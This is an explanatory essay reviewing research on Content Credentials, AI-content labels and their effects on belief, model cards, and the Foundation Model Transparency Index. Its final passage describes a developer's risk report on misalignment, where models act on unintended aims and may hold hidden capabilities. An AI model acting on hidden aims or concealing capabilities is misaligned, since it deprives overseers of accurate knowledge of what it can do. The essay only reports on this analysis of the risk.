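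A large survey can measure how accurately people judge posts. For *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showed 6,000 adults ten true posts and five false ones and paid a small bonus for each correct answer. The trial tested quizzes and warning labels, not credentials. The best combination raised the accuracy score for false posts by about 19 percent, and the score for true posts did not change significantly. The same method could test credentials, but the size of the gain doesn't carry over, because the labels stated outright that a post was false, which a credential never does.

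### The BBC's trials

The BBC helped found C2PA and has studied how audiences respond to provenance information since 2021. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes a survey of 200 people and interviews with 15 more. In the survey, 76 percent preferred a medium amount of detail. People mainly wanted to know where and when a picture was taken, who had made it, whether anyone had checked or edited it, and whether AI was involved.

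In March 2024 the BBC began a live trial on its news site. Marcus (2024), in *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, explains that most images sent in by the public have no signed history, so the BBC signed the results of its own checks instead. Journalists at BBC Verify, its fact-checking team, checked details such as location and weather, and searched for earlier copies. Readers could open a summary of these checks below the picture. Such a record is more useful than a camera's signature, because somebody has examined whether the picture shows what the story says. Its value depends on the journalists' work, because the signature only proves that nobody has altered their account.

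The most quoted result comes from *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024), in which 83 percent of respondents said they trusted the media more after seeing the credentials. Ninety-six percent found the credentials useful, and the same share found them informative. The study was a "self-selecting, limited audience trial" in which 1,200 people answered three multiple-choice questions. Respondents chose to take part, so they were probably more interested than most readers. The trial had no comparison group, and the trust question asked people to judge how their own trust had changed.

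Monday and Strappelli do not say how many readers saw the feature and ignored it, so the 83 percent result could come from a small minority of enthusiasts. Even the padlock, familiar for decades, was easy to overlook. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people to click wherever they would look for more about a shop's security, only half clicked on the padlock.

In separate BBC research on trust, showing provenance had a "primarily neutral" effect, with some signs of an increase. People who did not use the BBC trusted its news content more when shown provenance. The headline of Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* mentions only the possible increase, but the article also reports the neutral result for existing BBC users, whose trust was already high.

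In the three-country experiment, by contrast, credentials improved opinions of images slightly more among an outlet's regular users. But the BBC measured trust in content from one well-regarded broadcaster, while Trattner and colleagues compared regular users with other people on the credibility and transparency of images from six outlets. Regular BBC users may already have trusted the BBC so much that credentials could add little.

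The BBC also found that, without credentials, people trusted images from the public most, then stock images, and professional editorial images least. With credentials, they trusted all three equally, which Monday and Strappelli call an "equaliser of trust". This is an improvement if all the images were equally reliable, but it would make things worse if some deserved more trust than others.

Bevan and colleagues are frank that users still have difficulty understanding the signals, and they call for a concerted effort to explain them.

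### Is more trust in a genuine source a success?

Higher trust in the photographs could count as a gain in accuracy, even though the experiment contained no fakes. Trattner and colleagues cite research showing that people are generally worse at recognising true information than at recognising false news. If readers wrongly doubt genuine photographs, raising their trust in those photographs makes them more accurate. The pictures in the study were stock and editorial images from real news articles, so a reader who trusted them a little more was probably judging them more accurately.

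Credentials can also give readers a good reason for that trust. An impostor can copy the BBC's logo but can't produce its signature without its private key. If readers learned that real BBC pictures carry a signed record and fake ones don't, the record would help them tell the two apart. When people used an AI-made picture during the Gaza floods to suggest that journalists were staging the suffering, a reader could have compared it with a signed photograph of the flooded tents.

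These benefits depend on readers checking who signed the record. The three-country experiment could not test whether they do, because it included no credentials from an impostor. If people respond to the look of the panel, a forger could fool them by drawing a convincing panel on a fake picture, without any signature. The picture would fail in a validator, but few readers would use one.

A lack of trust in pictures may not be the main problem. The News Provenance Project, which tested a prototype news feed, found that people tended to accept almost all images at first glance. According to Nieman Lab, those who doubted a photo post usually did so because the caption or headline seemed slanted, not because they suspected the picture was faked. A credential that makes readers more comfortable with the picture may therefore distract them from a slanted caption or headline.

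The choice of outlets in the three-country experiment shows that whether a gain in trust is a success depends on the source. Document.no had the lowest trust rating in Norway, but Trattner and colleagues left it out, citing its documented history of spreading misinformation, and used the next lowest instead. This was defensible, but it excluded the Norwegian outlet for which a gain in trust would have been hardest to call a success.

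Bevan and colleagues explain that the certificates for verified news publishers confirm an organisation's identity and make no judgement on its editorial position. That is probably the right policy, since few people would want a technical body to decide which newspapers are honest. But an outlet with a poor record could therefore qualify, sign its pictures correctly and display the same panel. In the experiment, the outlets that people trusted least gained the most from the panel. The researchers wrote in their ethics checklist that "we envision no negative impact". The gain for low-trust outlets is a reason to be less confident, because some of them may deserve their low ratings.

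Higher trust can be a success in itself for a publisher, but it benefits readers only when the source deserves more trust than they were giving it. Readers can't judge that from the badge or from a rise in the trust score.

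## Whether AI labels change what people believe

An AI label uses ordinary words, so readers don't have to work out what a signature means, as they do with a Content Credentials badge. Someone who sees "made with AI" on the flood picture knows at once that the scene is synthetic, but may still wrongly conclude that there was no flood.

### Process and harm

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguished two aims that a label can have. A *process label*, such as "AI-generated", describes how somebody made the content. A *harm label*, such as "misleading", warns that the content could deceive people. Suppose four people post a picture of the high street with the caption "High street closed by flooding":

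| Post | "Made with AI" | "Misleading" |
|---|---|---|
| AI picture, and the street is flooded | Correct | Wrong about the claim |
| AI picture, and the street is dry | Correct | Correct |
| Genuine photograph of an old flood, and the street is dry | Wrong | Correct |
| Genuine photograph from today, and the street is flooded | Wrong | Wrong |

The first post might come from a council that had no photograph available. A reader who takes "made with AI" to mean "false" will think the road is open.

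The mistake is understandable because people treat pictures as evidence. Readers who learn that AI made the picture have good reason to stop relying on it, and should then believe in the flood only as much as the caption and its source justify. Their mistake is to treat the label as evidence against the flood and believe in it even less than that.

### What people take the words to mean

Epstein and colleagues studied the wording of labels in 2023. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that study correctly connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI content, but thought "deepfake" and "manipulated" meant that somebody intended to mislead them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), chose "AI-generated" for their experiment because Epstein and colleagues had found that it sounded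 fairly neutral to people in the United States, Mexico and Brazil.

Gamage and colleagues (2025) compared ten label designs that differed in tone, colour and icons, position and amount of detail. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues' summary, all ten made participants believe that AI had generated or edited the content. The design affected how much people trusted the label, but no design changed how much they engaged with the posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people are confused about what AI labels mean. People can therefore learn a picture's origin from a label and still not know what to conclude from it.

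In two online experiments, Gong, Peng and Cui (2026) found that ambiguous labels made people more likely to avoid the information. Meta's "AI info" label is similarly ambiguous, but the experiments did not test it.

Wittenberg and colleagues asked people how much each label had helped them understand how the content was made, and how much it had helped them tell whether the content was true. "AI-generated" is a process label, meant to explain how content was made, and people rated it much more helpful than "misleading" for that purpose, by 0.65 standard deviations. They also rated it more helpful than "misleading" for telling whether the content was true, by 0.21 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment by the same team, however, people rated "AI-generated" less helpful on truth than "false" and two other labels.

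These ratings show that many people read a judgement about truth into a label that contains none. They don't measure comprehension directly. A proper test would be to show people a labelled AI picture and ask whether the label means that the event pictured did not happen.

### AI pictures with false claims

Wittenberg and colleagues tested their labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some people saw no label, and others saw one in a small banner below the image. After a short distraction task, participants rated how strongly they believed the post's main claim. The table shows how much less people believed the claim when the post had a label than when it had none.

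| Wording of the label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 |
| False | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

The first three figures come from the October experiment and the last two from the December one, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little. A change of 0.14 standard deviations is modest. If 100 people in the unlabelled group were ranked from least to most convinced, it would move the person in 50th place to about 44th. A change of 0.34 would move them to about 37th.

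The plain "AI-generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the October experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that the "AI-generated" label would be ideal if the aim is to tell people where content came from without discouraging them from using it, but too weak if the aim is to stop false posts spreading.

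Pawelczyk and colleagues found a larger effect in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each. Six had genuine news photographs and six had pictures that AI had generated or altered, most of them about politics. One falsely showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Two groups of participants saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, and everyone rated whether the event shown had really happened.

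The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28, so the wording made no detectable difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a signal to be careful. But the text under "Misleading" also told people that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment can't show how a label that warned only that the post was misleading would have affected belief.

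In both studies, the labelled pictures were deceptive, so any fall in belief made people more accurate. A label that made people disbelieve every picture carrying it would have scored just as well.

### AI pictures with true claims

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also included true claims, to separate those possibilities. In April 2025 they surveyed 1,354 people, half in the US and half in the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, six of each of the four kinds in the flood table above. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. A third group saw one in three posts mislabeled, with some AI pictures missing the label and some human-made pictures carrying it.

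The researchers considered three ways labels might work. Labels might remind people to think about whether every post is true, make people examine only the labelled posts more carefully, or serve as a shortcut, so that people assume labelled posts are false and unlabelled ones are true. The results fitted the shortcut best. The table compares the posts in a setting with labels and one without.

| Picture | Claim | Change in belief in the claim |
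|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Down about 3 percentage points |
| AI-generated | True | Down about 5 points |
| Human-made | False | Up about 3 points |
| Human-made | True | No detectable change |

The first figure comes directly from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who found that people correctly rejected 84.9 percent of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. The second and third figures are rough conversions of the coefficients in their statistical model.

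The researchers also measured discernment with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a person believes, and F is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero.

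The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how cautious participants were overall, these scores correspond to believing about 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones without labels, and about 40 and 25 percent with them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels make people much worse at judging posts. There was also no sign of the improvement that labels are supposed to bring.

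The researchers could not find enough real posts that paired true claims with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of misleading posts to make them true. Some of these posts may have looked odd. People may also have wondered, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest, why anyone would illustrate real news with a realistic AI picture. If so, the label's effect could weaken as the practice becomes more common.

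The study had no group that saw only the captions, so some of the five-point fall in belief may be a reasonable response from people who had relied on a picture and then learned that it was not evidence. A caption-only group would show whether belief fell further than this response would explain.

Other experiments support the basic finding. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels correctly led people to see AI images as less authentic, but also made them less likely to believe or share the posts, even when the claims were true.

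### Text with an AI label

A text article has no picture whose value as evidence an AI label could reduce, so it is harder to justify believing the article less because of the label. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels used in most of this research. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

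The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. The article was the same with or without the label, so the label caused these differences. But everyone read about the same policy and no version was false, so the experiment could not test whether the label helps people tell true articles from false ones.

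Before reading the article, half the participants saw a short introduction to generative AI and its use in journalism. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it, calculated from their reported figures. One explanation is that the label was partly a shock to people who knew little about the technology. In mid-2024, when the survey took place, 53 percent of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were not sure. The label's effect could be smaller now if more people are familiar with the technology.

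Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people trusted headlines less when they had an AI label, even if they were true or a human had written them. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, this was because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. A label on an article that a journalist wrote and AI only tidied up could therefore mislead readers about both its origin and its accuracy.

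In an experiment by Lin and Zhang, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, 433 people rated eight posts about food safety and disease, written in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. An AI label made correct posts less credible and, as ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports, made false posts more credible. If this result holds up, AI labels on scientific text could make readers worse at telling true posts from false ones. Perhaps some readers consider machines impartial on technical subjects. But eight posts on two subjects are a narrow basis for a general rule, and the rise for false posts is the opposite of what the larger studies found for labelled AI pictures.

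Losing belief in true content is a serious problem because people already doubt true news more readily than they believe false news. Pfänder and Altay found this in a meta-analysis of 67 papers, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who cite it, found the same tendency in their own survey. A label that makes people more suspicious in general therefore makes the more common mistake worse.

### What happens to posts without labels

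A label may also affect how people see the posts around it. This idea comes from research on fact-checking, in which Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines had warnings, people became more likely to believe the headlines without them. In this *implied truth effect*, people seem to assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check.

Similarly, readers who know that a platform labels AI pictures might conclude that an unlabelled picture is a real photograph. Researchers call this *implied authenticity*. The inference would be sound if platforms labelled nearly all AI pictures, but they miss many. Readers might also assume that a real photograph has a true caption, which would be a mistake even if labelling were perfect, as the old photograph of a flood shows.

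Höltervennhoff and colleagues found evidence for the second error. People's belief in false claims with human-made pictures was about three points higher when AI pictures nearby had labels. Readers could not have learned from the labels that these claims were false, because the pictures were genuine and only the captions were wrong.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. If people took a missing label to mean that a claim was true, belief in true claims with human-made pictures should also have risen, but it did not. The researchers suggest that labels may instead draw attention to the new danger of AI and away from older tricks, such as taking a photograph out of context. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They also told the groups with labels that the platform used a system to label AI images. Few users of real platforms are told this, and it could have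 encouraged people to draw conclusions from a missing label.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test implied authenticity. Seeing labels on some pictures raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.057 standard deviations. This is about a fifth of the label's direct effect. When they looked at the two kinds of unlabelled picture separately, they got these results:

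| Unlabelled picture | Change in belief (0 to 1 scale) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | +0.024 | Yes |
| AI picture | +0.011 | No |

Most of the clear evidence therefore comes from genuine photographs of real events, where more belief is an improvement. A harmful effect, in which people become more willing to believe an AI fake because it has no label, is plausible but unproven here. Pawelczyk and colleagues say they had too few participants to separate the two effects with confidence.

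The German participants became more confident about real photographs of real events, but the larger survey, of 1,354 people, found no such change. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the general idea, because labelling only some posts made its participants see the unlabelled ones as more authentic. But perceived authenticity is a judgement about the picture, so that result does not show that people believed more false claims. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, so it may be limited to pictures, which people can more easily divide into real and fake.

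Höltervennhoff and colleagues go further and conclude that, where labels are present, people are more likely to fall for misinformation with unlabelled AI pictures. They base this on comparing a group that saw correct labels with a group that saw some wrong ones. People did worse on an AI fake when its label was missing than when it was there, but this comparison doesn't show that they do worse than people who see no labels at all, which implied authenticity would require.

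Even a small effect could matter, because far more posts lack labels than have them. Suppose a third of the AI pictures in a feed have labels, which is close to the share of deepfakes with labels in the August 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Using the German figures, and the higher estimate for unlabelled pictures, the average change in belief across all the AI pictures would be

(1/3 × −0.091) + (2/3 × 0.019) ≈ −0.018

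Belief in AI fakes would still fall overall unless fewer than about one in six had labels. This estimate assumes that labels have the same effect on unlabelled pictures whatever share of pictures is labelled, which nobody has established. It also leaves out old photographs with false captions, for which Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the clearest harm.

When Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" labels to some headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning as approval. A "human-made" label or a Content Credentials badge might do the same for pictures, but readers might take a label about a picture's origin as a guarantee that its caption is true.

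### Arguments that persuade despite the label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether labels protect people from AI-written arguments. They showed 1,601 Americans short messages about policies on geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, AI wrote all the messages, the researchers corrected the errors they found, and participants gave their opinion of the policy before and after reading.

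The label did not make the messages less persuasive. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that this was true even when participants recognised that AI had written the messages. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their label had no significant effect on support for universal basic income, although it made the article seem less accurate.

People who still find an argument convincing after learning that AI wrote it haven't necessarily made a mistake, so these results may not mean that labelling failed. A photograph of a flood is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, but the strength of an argument for paying college athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it. The label would matter more if the argument relied on facts that readers could not check, or if someone were using AI to make a view seem widely held.

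Video is a harder case for labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues list Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) among the studies that question whether labels work. That work concerns deepfake videos that still influence viewers who have been warned. Someone can reasonably still agree with an argument after learning that AI wrote it, but a viewer who accepts that a confession on video is fake has no good reason to think worse of the person shown, so any influence that remains is an error.

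### The case for labels

In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7 percent of those who had seen the AI labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5 percent did not. The researchers had also held five online discussion groups with 18 people from the US and the EU. Most participants had concerns about how labelling would work but still favoured it after hearing about the mistakes platforms make. Some hoped labels would protect older relatives. Others wanted to distinguish artists' work from AI work, or thought labels might correct unrealistic expectations of what the world looks like.

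Those last two purposes have nothing to do with misinformation. Someone choosing an illustration, or comparing their own face with a picture in a feed, may want to know that the picture is synthetic even though it contains no factual claim. A process label tells them this, and there is good evidence that people understand this part of the label.

The wish for protection is harder to satisfy. One participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not", but relying on labels in this way misled people in the survey. People are also poor judges of whether labels are reliable. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67.3 percent thought they had noticed AI images without one, and 48.9 percent thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have suggested these errors to them, but a public that wants labels, relies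 on them and can't tell when they are wrong could easily trust them too much.

In the British experiment, the AI label did not make people more worried about misinformation in general. But they saw only one label on one article, so the result is little evidence of how seeing labels every day would affect them.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Rijsbosch and colleagues sort earlier research into studies that found labels helpful and studies that found problems. They put the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues and by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in both groups. Both teams found that labels helped with labelled fakes but had a side effect elsewhere, so whether a study counts for or against labels can depend on which outcome a reader looks at.

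| Study | Labelled content | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI pictures only | Whether the claim was true, and whether they would engage with the post |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI-generated or altered pictures | Whether the event took place |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | AI pictures with true and false claims, and some human-made pictures | Whether the claim was true |
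| Wang and colleagues | One policy article | Accuracy, interest, support for the policy and worry about misinformation |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI-written policy arguments | Agreement with the policy |
| Lin and Zhang | True and false science posts | Credibility |

Results differ most for sharing and other engagement. Wittenberg and colleagues and Gamage and colleagues found that AI labels had little or no effect, while the two experiments with 11,044 people found that labels made people less willing to share. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other work in which engagement fell, and warn that this could discourage creators from declaring their use of AI. What people say in surveys about sharing may differ from what they do when a post appears in their feed.

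Whether labels improve readers' judgements also depends on how many of the labelled posts make false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims, so an AI label contained no information about whether a claim was true. On a real platform it might, because if most realistic AI pictures of disasters accompany false claims, a reader who treats the label as a warning will usually be right. The rough figures from their survey imply that labels on AI pictures would lead to more correct judgements only if about two-thirds or more of the accompanying claims were false, counting belief in a false claim and rejection of a true one as equal mistakes. The share could be that high for war footage from anonymous accounts but lower for posts by councils, charities and local newspapers.

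### Separating the picture from the claim

Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend teaching users that an AI label indicates where an image came from, not whether the post is misinformation. This would address the confusion directly, but their experiment did not test it. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience, not only the technique used. A label on the flood picture would then distinguish using AI to remove a speck of dust from using it to add the water.

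A label could also give both pieces of information: "AI-generated picture. The council has confirmed that the road is closed." Readers would then have no reason to judge whether the road is closed from the first sentence. Software can add that sentence to millions of posts, but somebody has to check whether the road is closed before the second can be written.

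## Whether model cards inform the people who rely on them

A label on a picture has room for only a few words, but a model card can hold test results, warnings and advice on use. Readers may still learn nothing from it. Suppose the insurer with customers on the flooded street wants to buy an AI model that assesses claims, and the seller's card has this entry:

> Limitations: may produce errors.

A card is *complete* if every required field is filled in, as this one is. It is *informative* if its contents support a conclusion that readers could not reach without it. This entry is not informative, because its warning that the model may produce errors applies to every model. A better entry would be: "In tests, the model wrongly rejected 9 percent of valid flood claims. We did not test it on claims for basement flats." The insurer could then have staff handle all claims for basement flats.

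A card is *understood* if its readers can say correctly what it establishes and can use it. Even the better entry is easy to misread. It means that the model rejects 9 percent of valid claims, but a manager might think that 9 percent of the model's rejections are wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are valid, and the model rejects 81 of those (9 percent) and 90 of the 100 invalid ones. Then 81 of its 171 rejections, or 47 percent, are mistakes. A manager who expected 9 percent would assign far too few people to appeals.

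### What model cards were meant to do

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany each released model. The proposal was a response to failures that came to light only after companies had put their systems into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later helped show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Because an overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure, the paper recommended that developers break down test results by group, such as age or skin type, and by combinations of groups.

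The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, developers should also list out-of-scope uses. One of the paper's examples, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", lets a reader rule out a use immediately.

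Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers including AI practitioners, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to understand a model better or to pursue remedies. A householder whose insurer rejected her claim belongs to this last group. Before using a card, she would have to learn that the insurer had used a model, find out which one and obtain its card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the format may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

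Her result also depends on more than the model. The model card would be the same whether the insurer used the model to choose which claims staff should examine or to reject claims automatically. A *system card* covers the whole product, including the data and software around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises in the system as a whole. A system card could describe the insurer's appeals procedure, which the model's developer may know nothing about.

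### What software can check

Automatic checking is easiest when a card is machine-readable, with a fixed name for each field. A checker compares the card with a list of required fields and permitted types of entry, then flags anything missing or malformed. A compliance tool can also link each legal or company rule to the fields that count as evidence for it. If the card is ordinary text, the software has to search for headings or keywords. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), for example, identified sections on environmental impact by searching for terms such as "CO2".

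*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious system for test results. It combines information from several public sources and checks whether each result comes with the details needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template and the model's text generation settings. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation the system looks for.

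The same system also compares the scores that different organisations report. It found differences above its 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of the groups of results that had scores from more than one organisation. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. The system can also trace a broad claim to the test behind it. In one example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" comes from the advanced section of the MATH-500 benchmark. Knowing this makes the score more informative for a reader who might have assumed it covered every MATH test.

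But a check for required fields would accept "may produce errors" as an entry. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) assessed cards with yes-or-no questions and acknowledged that the answers show whether information is present, not whether it is comprehensive or correct. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, measured 31 features, including a card's length and whether it has links or code. The researchers note that these features cannot distinguish a card that is merely long from one that explains limitations and responsible use. They also searched 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12. A keyword search still cannot show whether a section is useful, since the insurer's useless entry also contains the word "limitations".

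Checking that an entry is true is harder still. Software could confirm that "9 percent" is in the right format and matches the figure in a linked test report. But repeating the test requires access to the model and suitable insurance claims, and judging whether the test claims resembled the ones the insurer receives requires knowledge of the insurance business.

### What the cards contain

Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models posted on Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The table shows how often the cards included each section.

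| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Even the evaluation sections tended to give overall scores without the breakdown by group that was a main purpose of the original proposal. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2 percent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may stop a careful reader from misusing a model, but it gives no reason and doesn't help the reader judge uses it doesn't mention.

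By July 2024 the site had about 450,000 cards. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14 percent of them mentioned risks, and that 96 percent of those had text identical to text in a set of 2,672 cards. Copying can be reasonable, because an adapted model may inherit the original's faults, but readers cannot learn from the copied text whether the adaptation removed those faults or added new ones. A checker that looks for a risk section would give the original and every copy the same credit.

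*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which scores model documentation automatically, reported that more than 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics. This does not show that documentation has improved sixfold since 2022, because the newer sample was much smaller and the two studies defined their categories differently. Only about 20 percent of cards in the newer sample covered interpretability, or how people can make sense of a model's behaviour.

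Software also writes some of this documentation. In the 2022 data, model-building tools had apparently generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Researchers have since built systems that fill in missing parts of a card from papers and code, and *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for testing automatically written cards. These tools save time, and a program that measures energy use may be more accurate than a developer's guess. But if one program fills in the fields and another checks them, a card can receive a full score without anyone having thought about where the model might fail.

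### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies rather than individual model cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third edition, assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public documents with help from an AI agent.

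Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and discussed any disagreements. They then sent the results to the companies, which could clarify or add information. Their responses raised the average score by 9.71 points, to about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average transparency score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency got worse, and some companies did stop disclosing things they had published before. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, made several others stricter and assessed some companies for the first time. The scores describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so they are a poor guide to what a buyer would find today.

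The indicators became stricter partly because earlier editions had awarded points for disclosures that were not useful. A company could earn a point for describing a language model's capabilities, even as broadly as "text generation". The new version requires the company to state which capabilities it specifically trained the model for. This brings the index closer to measuring whether documents are informative as well as complete.

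The 2025 indicators still do not measure whether anybody understands companies' disclosures. The original indicators considered whether laypeople could follow a company's account of risks, but the short definitions of the 2025 indicators do not mention laypeople. A company can score well with technical documents that only specialists can use. Even the specialists, working with written criteria, disagreed about whether a disclosure was sufficient in 138 of 1,300 cases. A buyer without those criteria would probably find the documents harder to judge.

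The AI agent's results show that software can take over part of this work. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that they had found on eight. It was especially useful for finding details scattered across many pages, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to decide which findings answered the question.

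No company in the index adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. This omission makes the reported test scores less informative, since even an expert cannot tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because it had already seen the questions.

Liang and colleagues counted sections and Wan and colleagues scored disclosures, so neither study can show what readers learned.

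### The few tests with readers

There is little experimental evidence on whether model cards change what people understand or choose. Liang and colleagues tested whether cards affect downloads. One of them, an employee of Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or only a very short one. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards had not changed. The estimated effect is

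(change in models with new cards) − (change in the other models)

Downloads rose by 29.0 percent for 16 of the models, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent in the comparison group, so the new cards had no visible effect. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect.

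Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence that people understood the card. A detailed card might attract users just because it makes a model look well maintained. A card that clearly explained serious limitations should sometimes reduce downloads, because people would realise the model did not suit their purpose.

Rao and colleagues ran a better test of how people choose between models. Their system, RiskRAG, draws on existing model cards and records of real incidents to produce a report of a model's risks and precautions, organised by use. In the main study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar AI models for media-industry tasks, using standard model cards and RiskRAG's reports. With RiskRAG's reports, participants gave better-argued reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously. All three groups preferred these reports to the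 standard cards.

This is good evidence that the content and layout of a document affect how people reason about a model. The study compared two kinds of document, so it does not show that an ordinary card is better than none. More caution is not always an improvement, since a long list of risks could put readers off suitable models as well as unsuitable ones, much as some AI labels made people doubt true claims. In an earlier study by the same team, 74 percent of 50 developers preferred the new report when they had to argue for using a model in hiring, but a preference is even weaker evidence of understanding.

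*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) let people who work with data explore a model's behaviour instead of only reading about it. Participants said this helped them understand the model and what it meant for their work. The benefit depended on careful design, including layout, language and warnings. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and people in policy roles about which details they needed, and their system now has separate views for research and policy readers. Separate views are a sensible response to different needs, but the interviews could not show whether readers draw correct conclusions from either one.

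The participants in all these studies were professionals. None were people like the householder, who are subject to the decisions of a model they did not choose.

### A risk report and its reviewers

The largest AI developers now publish documents far longer than the original one or two pages. In August 2026 Anthropic released a 186-page *risk report*, in which a developer makes its case for how dangerous its models are. One section of the *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It breaks the argument into eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low.

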